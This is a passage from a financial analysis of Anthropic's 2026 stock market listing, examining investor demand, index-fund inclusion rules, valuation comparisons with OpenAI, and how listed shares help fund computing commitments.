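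The first company therefore keeps its advantage only to the extent that investors don't want to switch. Selling at a profit can mean paying tax, and an investor who has spent months studying one company may not want to start again with another. But owners of listed shares are free to sell them, and large investors rebalance all the time.

The manager could also make room by selling other shares. Before November, investors who wanted exposure to AI models held Alphabet, Microsoft or Nvidia as imperfect substitutes, and they could sell some of those shares once a company focused on AI models was listed. Those holdings are worth trillions of dollars, so even a record IPO would use up only a small part of them. Investors could sell more of them later to buy OpenAI's shares.

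If buyers pay for a new listing by selling similar shares, the prices of those shares should fall. Matías Braun and Borja Larrain tested this in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009), using 254 IPOs in emerging markets. They grouped each market's existing shares by how closely their returns moved with the new company's, and compared the groups in the month of the IPO. The groups that moved most closely with the new company fell relative to the others, and the effect lasted. It was stronger when the IPO was large and when the country's market was less integrated with the rest of the world.

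These results support the idea that investors will take on only a limited amount of any one kind of risk. They probably overstate the effect for the United States, where investors from all over the world can buy. They also imply a loss for the first company to list. Anthropic's stock will presumably move more like OpenAI's than any other, so Anthropic's shareholders can expect to lose something when OpenAI lists.

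US share indexes fell on the day of Anthropic's debut. Investors may have sold technology shares to buy the new ones, but worries about AI would have pushed down the same shares, so it is hard to tell whether the listing drew money away from other companies.

### What the order books showed

SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it listed in June. If giant listings use up a fixed pool of money, Anthropic should have struggled to raise money five months later.

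Reports of Anthropic's order book suggested the opposite. On 12 November, when Anthropic and its founders were seeking up to $64.4 billion, investors had ordered about six times the shares available, according to *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026). Four days later, orders were close to seven times the shares available and ahead of SpaceX's pace, according to *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) put the total by the first day of trading at nearly $500 billion for $81 billion of shares.

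Ehsan also warns that such orders are non-binding and inflated. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, calls them almost meaningless as a measure of real demand. Institutions order more than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction of it. Kedrosky himself once bid for all of Facebook's IPO, knowing the bid was not binding. The banks set the size of the offering, help to set the price, collect the orders and leak the result.

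His extreme case is Unitree, a Chinese robot maker that listed in August 2026. Individual investors ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them, and the shares opened at nearly five times the offer price. Within a week, people who bought at the opening high had lost 46% of their money, though anyone who got shares in the offering was still far ahead.

Anthropic's share price gives a rough check on how much of the demand in its order book was real. Investors had ordered more than $400 billion of shares that they did not receive. If they had wanted that much at $83, they could have bought on 24 November, when the shares closed at $81.91. The whole public offering was worth only $93.5 billion at the offer price, so serious buying by even a tenth of these investors would probably have held the price up. That buying did not happen that day, which suggests Kedrosky is largely right.

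The terms of the sale are better evidence because investors paid real money. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first proposed, and it seems to have sold more of them too. At $78, the top of that range, $64.4 billion would have bought about 826 million shares, but the company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. If demand had been running out, Anthropic would have had to cut the price or the number of shares. Together, SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $180 billion of shares to the public in just over five months, roughly four times what all US IPOs raised in 2025.

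This is strong evidence against the idea that a giant listing exhausts the market, but weaker evidence about whether one company focused on AI would take investors' money from another. SpaceX's business was mostly rockets and satellites, so people who bought its shares in June might still have wanted shares in an AI developer in November. Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast, with a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October according to The Straits Times, so investors might have bought its shares even if similar companies had already listed.

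### How much depended on small investors

Both the Journal and Nolan expected the first company to list to do especially well with individual investors, who had fewer ways than large funds to buy into private companies. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for them, and small investors in Europe could take part too, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*.

Still, a 20% ceiling means that at least four-fifths of the shares went to buyers who did not need a special allocation, mainly institutions. Even if every individual buyer had spent all their AI money on Anthropic, a similar offering by OpenAI would lose buyers for at most a fifth of its shares. The effect could be larger in later trading, where individuals can buy as much as they like.

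The argument does not apply to the $26 billion private sale, because the seven companies that bought those shares had business reasons to invest that mutual funds do not have. Nvidia, which planned to buy about $10 billion of the shares, had already invested in OpenAI's private round and did not have to choose between the two companies.

### Index funds as a second source of buyers

Index funds have to buy a company's shares once their index adds it, whether or not their managers want a pure-play AI stock or have room for one. The company's listing date therefore affects when these funds must buy.

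The table lists each index's entry rules for a very large American IPO in late 2026, when Anthropic went public.

| Index | Usual wait after listing | Value that counts towards the weight | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | Three times the float, up to the full listed value | 21 December 2026 |
| MSCI large-cap | About 10 trading days | Float | 1 December 2026 |
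| Russell 1000 | About 5 trading days | Float | After the close on 11 December 2026, if it qualified |
| S&P 500 | At least 12 months, plus a profit test | Float, which must be at least 10% of the company | November 2027 at the earliest |

Most of the waiting times come from Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), but actual dates can differ from them. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq added Anthropic in reviews they had already scheduled for December, so it joined later than it might have. SpaceX entered the Russell 1000 about a week after its debut and the Nasdaq-100 in less than a month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). MSCI, by contrast, brought Anthropic's entry forward.

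#### The rules that changed in 2026

Nasdaq changed its rules for joining the Nasdaq-100 shortly before SpaceX listed. Previously, a large newly listed company had to wait at least three months and could join only at the annual reshuffle or as a replacement for another member. Since 1 May, a newly listed company whose total value ranks among the top 40 members can join after 15 trading days. Under Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026), no other company has to leave, so the index can temporarily have more than 100 members.

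Nasdaq also replaced its requirement that a company's float be at least 10% of its shares with the limit of three times the float. It had first proposed five times, according to the summary of its consultation (Nasdaq, 2026). Asset managers mostly supported quick entry, but several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that markets would have less time to find a sensible price and that index funds could buy unproven or overvalued shares.

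Nasdaq also had a commercial reason for the change. It runs both the exchange and the index, and it competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, relays reports that SpaceX made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq. If those reports are right, SpaceX had to bargain for a rule that Anthropic could then use without negotiating, as OpenAI can in 2027.

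S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), by contrast, decided in June not to relax the S&P 500's entry rules for very large companies. It had considered halving the 12-month wait, waiving the 10% minimum float and exempting these companies from the profit test. It did loosen the float requirement for its broader market indexes. To enter the S&P 500, a company must still have made a net profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined.

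Entry to the S&P 500 will depend far more on profits than on which company listed first. Large accounting charges count in that test, so Anthropic's loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 would disqualify it if those quarters were still among the latest four. Those quarters will have dropped out by the time Anthropic completes 12 months of trading, but it will still need profits in 2027. OpenAI did not expect to make money until 2030. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) makes a similar point about SpaceX, which Evercore ISI analysts did not expect to earn an annual profit until 2027.

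#### A worked example

The amount of a company's stock that index funds have to buy depends on its float, the shares the public can trade. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion but its float is only 7% of its shares, an index that weights by float treats it as a company worth $105 billion. Before the IPO, Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up only 0.05% to 0.15% of its US total market fund.

Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion with a 6% float, or $60 billion. The index would value the company at three times its float, or $180 billion, which gave a weight of about 1% in March 2026. Funds tracking the index with $600 billion would then have to buy about $6 billion of shares, or 10% of the float.

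The same method works for Anthropic with a few assumptions:

- The float is the 1,127 million shares that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold to the public. The 313 million shares sold privately do not count, since Nasdaq can leave out shares held by strategic investors.
- Nasdaq's ratio from March, 1% of the index for every $180 billion, still holds.
- Funds tracking the index have $800 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) says the true figure is higher than that.

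The table uses two prices, the $83 offer price and the $121.04 at which the shares closed on 3 December.

| Step | At $83 | At $121.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the float | $93.5 billion | $136.4 billion |
| Value the index counts (three times the float) | $280.6 billion | $409.2 billion |
| Weight in the index | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Shares that funds must buy, in dollars | $12.5 billion | $18.2 billion |
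| Shares that funds must buy, in number | 150 million | 150 million |
| Part of the float | 13% | 13% |

A higher share price raises the cost of the purchase but does not change how many shares the funds need to buy. If the index counted the float only once, as MSCI does, the funds would need a third as many.

Under the Nasdaq-100's rules before May, Anthropic's float, about 8.5% of its existing shares, would have been too small for the index. The company would have stayed out until its float passed 10%, and then the index would have counted its full value. At $1.58 trillion, the same ratio gives purchases of about $70 billion.

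Professional estimates of the buying vary widely, and most are lower than those in the table. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expected about $4.6 billion. Inquisitr cites market estimates of roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from one fund, Invesco QQQ. Parekh reports that JPMorgan expected more than $12 billion, compared with about $8.5 billion for SpaceX in July. JPMorgan's figure implies an index weight of about 1.5%. The ratio from March is probably the weakest assumption in the example, because Nasdaq rounded it and the index has changed since.

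The total is larger with other indexes included. Business Standard cites an estimate by the bank Berenberg that index funds of all kinds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month. The research firm Intropic put the buying at 29% of the shares sold in the IPO. The two estimates roughly agree if Intropic based its percentage on the $64.4 billion that Anthropic was then seeking, since 29% of that is $18.7 billion.

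#### Does index buying favour the first company?

Buying by index funds gives the first company an earlier boost without taking anything away from the second. If OpenAI lists on the Nasdaq and is large enough, the same rules will require the funds to buy its shares, however much Anthropic they already own. Because index funds keep almost no spare cash, they will pay for OpenAI by selling a little of everything else they hold, including Anthropic, much as they sold other shares to buy Anthropic.

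Anthropic received none of this money directly, since index funds buy from existing shareholders. It could still benefit if the funds' buying raised the share price, which did rise as the entry dates approached. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares gained about 11% on Friday 27 November to close at $91.88, shortly before MSCI added them. A later EconoTimes item dates that close to 4 December, which cannot be right. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported that the shares had already reached $121.04 by 3 December, nearly 50% above their lowest close.

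Index funds can explain only part of that rise. Pejic attributes the jump in the days before 1 December both to MSCI and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards. Parekh links an 8% gain on 3 December to the Nasdaq-100 announcement, but MarketWatch says the announcement came late that day, so a large part of the gain may have come before it. The recovery added about $500 billion to Anthropic's market value, many times what anyone expected index funds to spend.

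### Plenty of money, but many more shares to come

The evidence from 2026 suggests that demand was ample. Investors bought a record amount of SpaceX stock in June and an even larger amount of Anthropic stock in November, the latter at a price above the planned range. Neither the legal limits on funds nor the index rules reserve space for whichever AI company lists first. Demand was limited at any given price, and Anthropic's shares dropped below $83, but buyers returned within days.

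None of this directly tests the claim about a second pure play, because OpenAI has not yet tried to sell its shares. If OpenAI lists in 2027, it may compete for investors' money mainly with Anthropic shares coming out of lock-up, rather than with Anthropic's completed IPO. Up to 303 million of those shares could go on sale from 15 December, about twice as many as index funds would have to buy in the worked example. Parekh notes that further releases follow over 12 months.

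Anthropic shares not sold in the public offering were worth about $1.4 trillion at the 3 December price. Many belong to founders and long-term investors who may not want to sell. But if holders sold a tenth of these shares during 2027, buyers would need about $140 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its IPO and private sale combined. OpenAI would be seeking money from the same investors at the same time.

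## How the first company's share price sets the terms for the second

Investors with plenty of money still have to decide what OpenAI is worth. They will probably start from the share price of its closest rival, Anthropic, which has been public since 19 November. Some commentators think that price means OpenAI can no longer list without an embarrassing cut in its valuation.

### Valuing a company that loses money

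Banks usually value a company by finding similar companies, dividing each one's total value by its yearly profit, and applying the resulting multiple to the profit of the company being valued. They then adjust the result for differences in growth and risk. If the company loses money, they use revenue instead of profit.

A revenue multiple reflects profits that investors expect years later. In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook note from June, Rolfes (2026) calculated how much cash the company would have to produce to justify its $965 billion valuation. He assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow, the cash left after all spending, eventually grows by 3% a year. On these assumptions, an investor who paid $965 billion in mid-2026 would need the company to be worth about $1.43 trillion by the end of 2029. Growth supplies 3 points of the 12% return, so free cash flow has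 to supply the other 9, or about $129 billion in 2030.

Rolfes gives a range of $120 billion to $135 billion in free cash. If 30% to 35% of revenue became free cash, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion that year, against a run rate of $47 billion when he wrote. The result depends heavily on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Rolfes thought Anthropic would be worth only $180 billion to $290 billion if its gross margin were below 35%.

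At a Fortune conference on 7 December, Nizar Tarhuni, who runs research at PitchBook, said it was hard to get investors to stake 80% of a company's value on what happens after year 12. He thought they made an exception for Anthropic because it was growing as fast as a young start-up despite its enormous size, which let them put more weight on the next two or three years. *Wall Street still can't price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that another speaker, Ashley MacNeill of the investment firm Vista Equity Partners, expected new financial measures designed for AI companies.

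Until investors settle on such measures, the company that publishes its accounts first has some influence over which ones they choose. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* quotes Lise Buyer, a partner at the IPO advisory firm Class V Group, who says the first company "gets to define 'the playing field'". She means which companies count as comparable, what the valuation is and which measures show success. The second company must accept those terms or explain to investors why it should be treated differently.

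Analysts build a spreadsheet for the first company and then fill in the same columns for the second. The SEC requires standard accounts from both, but each company also chooses extra measures to emphasise. Rolfes thought Anthropic had chosen measures that flattered it, namely run-rate revenue, which is higher than its revenue over the past year, and a profit figure that left out pay in shares. He expected Anthropic's gross margin to become the benchmark for OpenAI's.

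### Anthropic's multiple applied to OpenAI

The two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 look similar in growth but very different in losses. Anthropic published its figures in its IPO filing. OpenAI's are less certain because they come from unnamed people and documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives most of OpenAI's figures. The company's operating loss of $13.5 billion comes from a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

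| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth one quarter earlier | 144% | 18% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $567 million | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | -109% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. At the $83 offer price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, so investors paid about 22 times yearly revenue. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes to $40 billion a year, so at the same multiple it would be worth about $880 billion.

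That is slightly more than the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's last completed round, in March, but 30% less than the $1.25 trillion OpenAI has sought since the autumn. At $1.25 trillion, new investors would be paying 31 times revenue for the company with much larger losses. Some have done so. OpenAI had completed an $11 billion first part of the round by early November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

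OpenAI was already more expensive relative to its revenue before either company listed. In June, Rolfes put Anthropic's valuation at 20.5 times run-rate revenue and OpenAI's at 26 to 34 times.

The $880 billion figure depends heavily on which day's Anthropic share price is used. Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, which implies a fully diluted valuation of about $2.2 trillion and a multiple of 32. The same multiple would value OpenAI at $1.29 trillion, just above its target. Anthropic's lowest close, on 24 November, implied a value of about $870 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's implied value therefore rose by more than $400 billion in nine days on the same revenue.

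### Growth, cloud partners and losses

Comparing the companies on one quarter's revenue ignores that OpenAI's growth sped up sharply in the third quarter while Anthropic's slowed. Run-rate revenue captures some of this because it is based on the most recent weeks or months. OpenAI told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's was $81 billion a month later.

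Forecasts for 2027 favour OpenAI more. It has told investors to expect $105 billion, three times its forecast for 2026, while bank analysts expect $135 billion to $137 billion from Anthropic. Investors have reason to be wary of OpenAI's forecast, since the company has reason to be optimistic. In October it reported a run rate $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

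The companies also account for their cloud partners' share of sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $25. Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and lists the $25 as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI would report only the $75 for some of its partner sales. Either way the company has $75 left to cover its other costs, so the choice affects revenue but not profit.

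In April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic was overstating its revenue "by roughly $8 billion". A person close to Anthropic replied that the company makes the sale and the cloud provider only distributes the product, which is a reason under accounting rules to report the full price. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reports both positions.

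If Dresser was right that Anthropic's run rate was overstated by $8 billion, her complaint helps OpenAI, because it means investors were paying a higher multiple of Anthropic's revenue. The $8 billion was about 27% of Anthropic's run rate at the time, which was $30 billion. Taking 27% off the third-quarter figure leaves about $50 billion a year, so investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion were paying 30 times revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth $1.2 trillion.

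The table applies Anthropic's multiple to OpenAI on each of these measures, before any allowance for OpenAI's losses.

| Yearly revenue used | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's value at Anthropic's $83 offer price | OpenAI's value at Anthropic's $121.04 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter times four | $68 billion | $40 billion | $880 billion | $1.29 trillion |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion | $50 billion | $930 billion | $1.35 trillion |
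| Forecast for 2027 | $136 billion | $105 billion | $1.16 trillion | $1.69 trillion |
| Third quarter times four, with Anthropic's cut by 27% | $50 billion | $40 billion | $1.21 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

Whichever revenue measure is used, OpenAI's implied value is below its $1.25 trillion target at the offer price and above it at the December price two weeks later.

Losses lower all these figures. Applying the same multiple to both companies assumes that a dollar of revenue will eventually produce as much cash at OpenAI as at Anthropic. If investors instead expect Anthropic to keep 30 cents of each dollar and OpenAI to keep 20, OpenAI's multiple should be a third lower, and the results in the table's first row fall to about $590 billion and $860 billion.

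Nobody can say with confidence how large the discount should be. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss shrank from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter, although it grew in dollars. But Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, while OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the full year and another $40 billion in 2027, as The Information reported. Both companies' cash figures appear in a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷”* ("Beware of OpenAI Becoming the AI Industry's Next Big Blow-Up", 2026).

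The same commentary compares the two companies' valuations as multiples of their forecast revenue for 2027. It puts Anthropic at 11.2 times revenue on 1 December and OpenAI at 11.9 times, assuming a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and concludes that the weaker company was asking the higher price. But its value for Anthropic, $1.52 trillion, appears to count only existing shares. On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion that day, which is closer to 15 times revenue. That makes OpenAI the cheaper of the two on this measure, as it should be given its losses.

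### Is OpenAI caught in a down-round trap?

Pejic says OpenAI is in a "down-round trap". He expects an IPO to value the company far below $1.25 trillion, which would raise comparatively little cash and damage investors' belief in its growth. Staying private would also be difficult because OpenAI needs so much money. For this to be a trap, investors must judge OpenAI by Anthropic's price, OpenAI must compare poorly, its valuation must fall below what private investors paid, and the lower price must do serious harm.

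#### Investors will judge OpenAI by Anthropic

OpenAI seems to have believed this too. In October, Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that the company wanted to finish its private round before Anthropic's filing led to side-by-side comparisons, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. Edward Best, a capital markets lawyer not involved in the deal, also thought OpenAI might want to set its valuation before investors had a benchmark.

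After the IPO, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's $1.5 trillion price, well below the $2 trillion first expected, had made OpenAI's price harder to defend. One investor in both companies told the newspaper that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

But OpenAI had cut its price before Anthropic sold any shares to the public. On 20 October OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. By 11 November, a week before Anthropic set its offer price, OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and it later put the size of the round at up to $20 billion. Anthropic published its S-1 between 20 October and 11 November, so the accounts in it may have hurt OpenAI before Anthropic's share price could. OpenAI's lower run rate was also recent news, and investors had already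 begun arguing for a lower valuation of Anthropic. Landymore adds that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances, which would have been a problem even without a rival.

#### OpenAI will do badly in the comparison

It clearly does on losses. OpenAI's best reply is that its business is different, with 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers. David Yakobovitch, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, told Morningstar that the company could become like Google, Apple, Microsoft or Amazon. If public investors agreed, they might compare OpenAI with those companies when valuing it and accept heavy spending now for a huge audience later.

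That case has become harder to make, because OpenAI's business has been growing more like Anthropic's. OpenAI's president said in early November that most of its revenue now came from companies. At the third quarter's pace, consumers were therefore bringing in less than $20 billion a year, or under $17 per weekly user. OpenAI may have a lot of room to earn more from them, but in August its advertising was on course for only $1 billion a year.

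New models are a better reply, since they have already raised revenue. Bloomberg credited them, along with price cuts and a push into AI agents, for OpenAI's strong third quarter. The company's forecast of $35 billion for 2026 leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. At 22 times annualized revenue for that quarter, OpenAI would be worth $1.1 trillion. The forecast looks cautious, because OpenAI would meet it even if revenue stayed at September's rate. If OpenAI reaches the $70 billion run rate it has predicted for the end of the year, it would bring in nearly $16 billion in the quarter, and the same multiple would value it at about $1.4 trillion.

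Both results assume that Anthropic's multiple holds. If Anthropic's growth keeps slowing, investors may pay less for each dollar of its revenue, and OpenAI would lose some of the benefit of its own growth.

#### The result will be below what private investors paid

Private investors have paid two different prices in 2026. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, those who put in $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion would have a gain, while those in the newer round would start with a loss. The gain might still disappoint the March investors. In April, one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that joining the March round made sense only if one assumed an IPO valuation of at least $1.2 trillion.

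Two investors told the same newspaper in December that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood towards AI improved. Pejic goes further and thinks the IPO price would come "nowhere near" the target. His article appeared on 4 December, the day after Anthropic closed at $121.04. With Anthropic's shares at that price, OpenAI could reach $1.25 trillion only if investors barely discounted it for its losses, which is unlikely. But with a 20% discount, it would still be worth just over $1 trillion on third-quarter revenue.

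#### A lower price will do real harm

Pejic's point about cash is weaker than it sounds. To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 4.8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 6.8% at $880 billion. At the lower valuation, existing owners would give up an extra 2% of the company, but OpenAI would have the same money to spend on computing. The harm to its reputation is harder to measure, but Altman evidently takes it seriously, since he reportedly refused in June to list for less than $1 trillion.

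OpenAI can also wait, and by December it was aiming for the first half of 2027. PitchBook (2026) thought mid- to late 2027 was more realistic, because investors would want several more quarters of evidence that OpenAI could pay for its commitments. Waiting takes money, though, and raising it privately no longer gives OpenAI a valuation independent of Anthropic's. Private investors can see Anthropic's share price, and they know they could buy those shares instead and sell them the next day. At the start of December the $20 billion round was still open, and one financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown any interest.

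"Trap" therefore seems too strong. OpenAI would probably have had to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion if it had listed in the week after Anthropic did. By early December a valuation of about $1 trillion was plausible again, and the main change was in Anthropic's share price. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying it is "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window".

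### How Anthropic's price can help OpenAI

Investors tend to pay less for a company they cannot judge. Before November, they had no public accounts from an American company that made most of its money from leading AI models. Jill Chase, a partner at CapitalG, said on the Fortune panel that investors had concentrated on chipmakers and cloud companies and were "sort of guessing about the rest". She called Anthropic's listing a favour to public and private markets. She had reason to welcome it, since CapitalG belongs to Alphabet, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. But anyone can now see what it costs to run a large AI developer. If those costs reassure investors about the industry, OpenAI benefits without having published anything.

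OpenAI's accounts will affect Anthropic in turn. Rolfes imagines Anthropic reporting a gross margin of 44% and OpenAI reporting 25%. Investors might reward Anthropic for the difference, or they might decide that the normal margin for an AI developer is between the two and that Anthropic's is likely to fall. Rolfes still considers filing first an advantage, because OpenAI would have to explain the difference.

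Benveniste, Ljungqvist, Wilhelm and colleagues (2003) found in *Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services* that companies attempting an IPO learn from how others are faring at the time. They use that experience to set their terms and to decide whether to go ahead.

The same study found that first-day gains and the number of IPOs rise together across the whole market. But among companies that list at about the same time and whose values depend on a common factor, more IPOs go with smaller first-day gains. The study suggests that banks treat such offerings almost as a bundle. Finding out what investors will pay for a new kind of company is costly, and a bank that handles several similar IPOs can spread that cost among them. This could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, since Rolfes reported in June that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on both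 offerings. Bankers who had seen investors' orders for Anthropic would know better how to price OpenAI's shares.

Michelle Lowry and William Schwert found in *IPO Market Cycles* (2002) that more companies go public after periods of large first-day gains, mainly because of what companies and banks learn while an offering is under review. When investors value a group of companies more highly than expected, offer prices rise by less than the news would justify, so the shares jump on the first day and more companies file. But the average first-day gain at the time a company files does not predict that company's own gain. Anthropic's 17% first-day rise therefore doesn't indicate that OpenAI's shares will jump too, because OpenAI's banks will know about it when they set the price.

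Both studies cover large numbers of mostly small companies. A bank with ten recent comparables can average out the unusual ones, but OpenAI has only one close comparable, whose price rose by nearly 50% in nine days. OpenAI can still list after Anthropic's shares have risen and wait if they have fallen, as long as its private investors keep funding it.

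## What listed shares buy: computing, staff, acquisitions and customers' trust

On 1 June, the day Anthropic announced its draft S-1, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) warned that the first company to raise money on the US stock market would gain "an immediate advantage" in securing chips, data centres and skilled staff. After Anthropic's debut, Pejic similarly argued that more cash often leads directly to better models, and that Anthropic could now raise money from stock market investors while OpenAI could not.

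The argument holds only if a listing raises money that a company could not raise privately, and if the first company to list can turn that money into computing power before its rival lists.

### Why AI companies need money early

AI developers have to reserve computing capacity years before they know how much revenue it will bring in. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it reserved too little capacity, and might not earn enough to pay for it if it reserved too much. He said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand fell short. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports his remarks.

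That caution costs money when demand is strong. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which turned an operating profit into a loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with more cash can risk signing long contracts sooner, and its suppliers have less reason to fear that it won't pay.

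### What a listing adds to a company's ways of raising money

An IPO is often the first of several share sales. A listed company can later sell new shares at close to the market price. After about a year of filing its reports on time, it can normally register such sales in advance and complete them within days. At its share price on 3 December, Anthropic would have raised about $12 billion by selling 100 million new shares, less than 1% of the company. OpenAI's private round had raised $11 billion by early November, after at least five weeks of talks.

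Anthropic probably can't use this advantage yet. Underwriters usually make a newly listed company promise not to sell more shares for a while, often 180 days. Under a 180-day restriction, Anthropic would have to wait until mid-May 2027, and OpenAI hopes to list in the first half of that year.

Listed companies can also issue convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $100 borrows $10 billion through notes that convert at $125. If the shares reach $150, the lenders can exchange the notes for 80 million shares worth $12 billion. If the shares stay below $125, the lenders get their $10 billion back. Lenders accept lower interest in return for the possible gain, which is worth more to them if they can see the share price every day and sell the shares at once.

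A listing can also make ordinary debt cheaper, because lenders can read the company's accounts every quarter and know it may be able to sell shares if it runs short of cash. On a debt of $36 billion, cutting the interest rate by one percentage point saves $360 million a year.

Private companies can borrow on that scale as well. While Anthropic was private, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were seeking lenders for a deal of roughly $36 billion, in which a specially created company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment described the terms in *Anthropic's S-1* but could not confirm that the deal had closed. Broadcom was to support the chips' resale value, which would make the loans safer for the senior lenders.

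Amazon had also put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It also agreed to give Anthropic a credit line that grows as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. The expiry date suggests that Amazon expected a listed Anthropic to find other lenders by then.

These deals depended on partners with their own reasons to help. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing, and Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). A listed company can also borrow from lenders who have no other business with it.

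The timing of the two companies' spending commitments weakens Bloomberg's argument, however. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments more than two weeks before its debut, and OpenAI had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data centre spending while private. Suppliers may have been counting on both companies to go public eventually, but neither company needed listed shares to sign the contracts. Anthropic's IPO therefore did more to help it pay for capacity than to help it reserve any.

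### The money raised and the bills to come

The $81.3 billion first reported for Anthropic's IPO is about 9% of its $895.4 billion in commitments. Including the underwriters' extra shares and the private sale, Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees. EconoTimes reports that its commitments had reached $900.9 billion in the S-1 amendment of 10 November.

| Anthropic's commitments | Amount | Share that $117.6 billion would cover |
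|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | All, with $46.9 billion left over |
| Expected by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 26% |
| Total, running to 2045 | $900.9 billion | 13% |

From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year. One year at that rate would use up everything it raised in November. The rest has to come mostly from customers, and according to the S-1, Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends on revenue growth. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the first 12 months.

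Anthropic may end up paying less than the $895.4 billion it has committed, because $213.8 billion of that depends on contract conditions or comes with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside the total. The money Anthropic raised equals between 11% and 17% of what it may have to pay, depending on which amounts count. Some of the payments may be for capacity it never uses.

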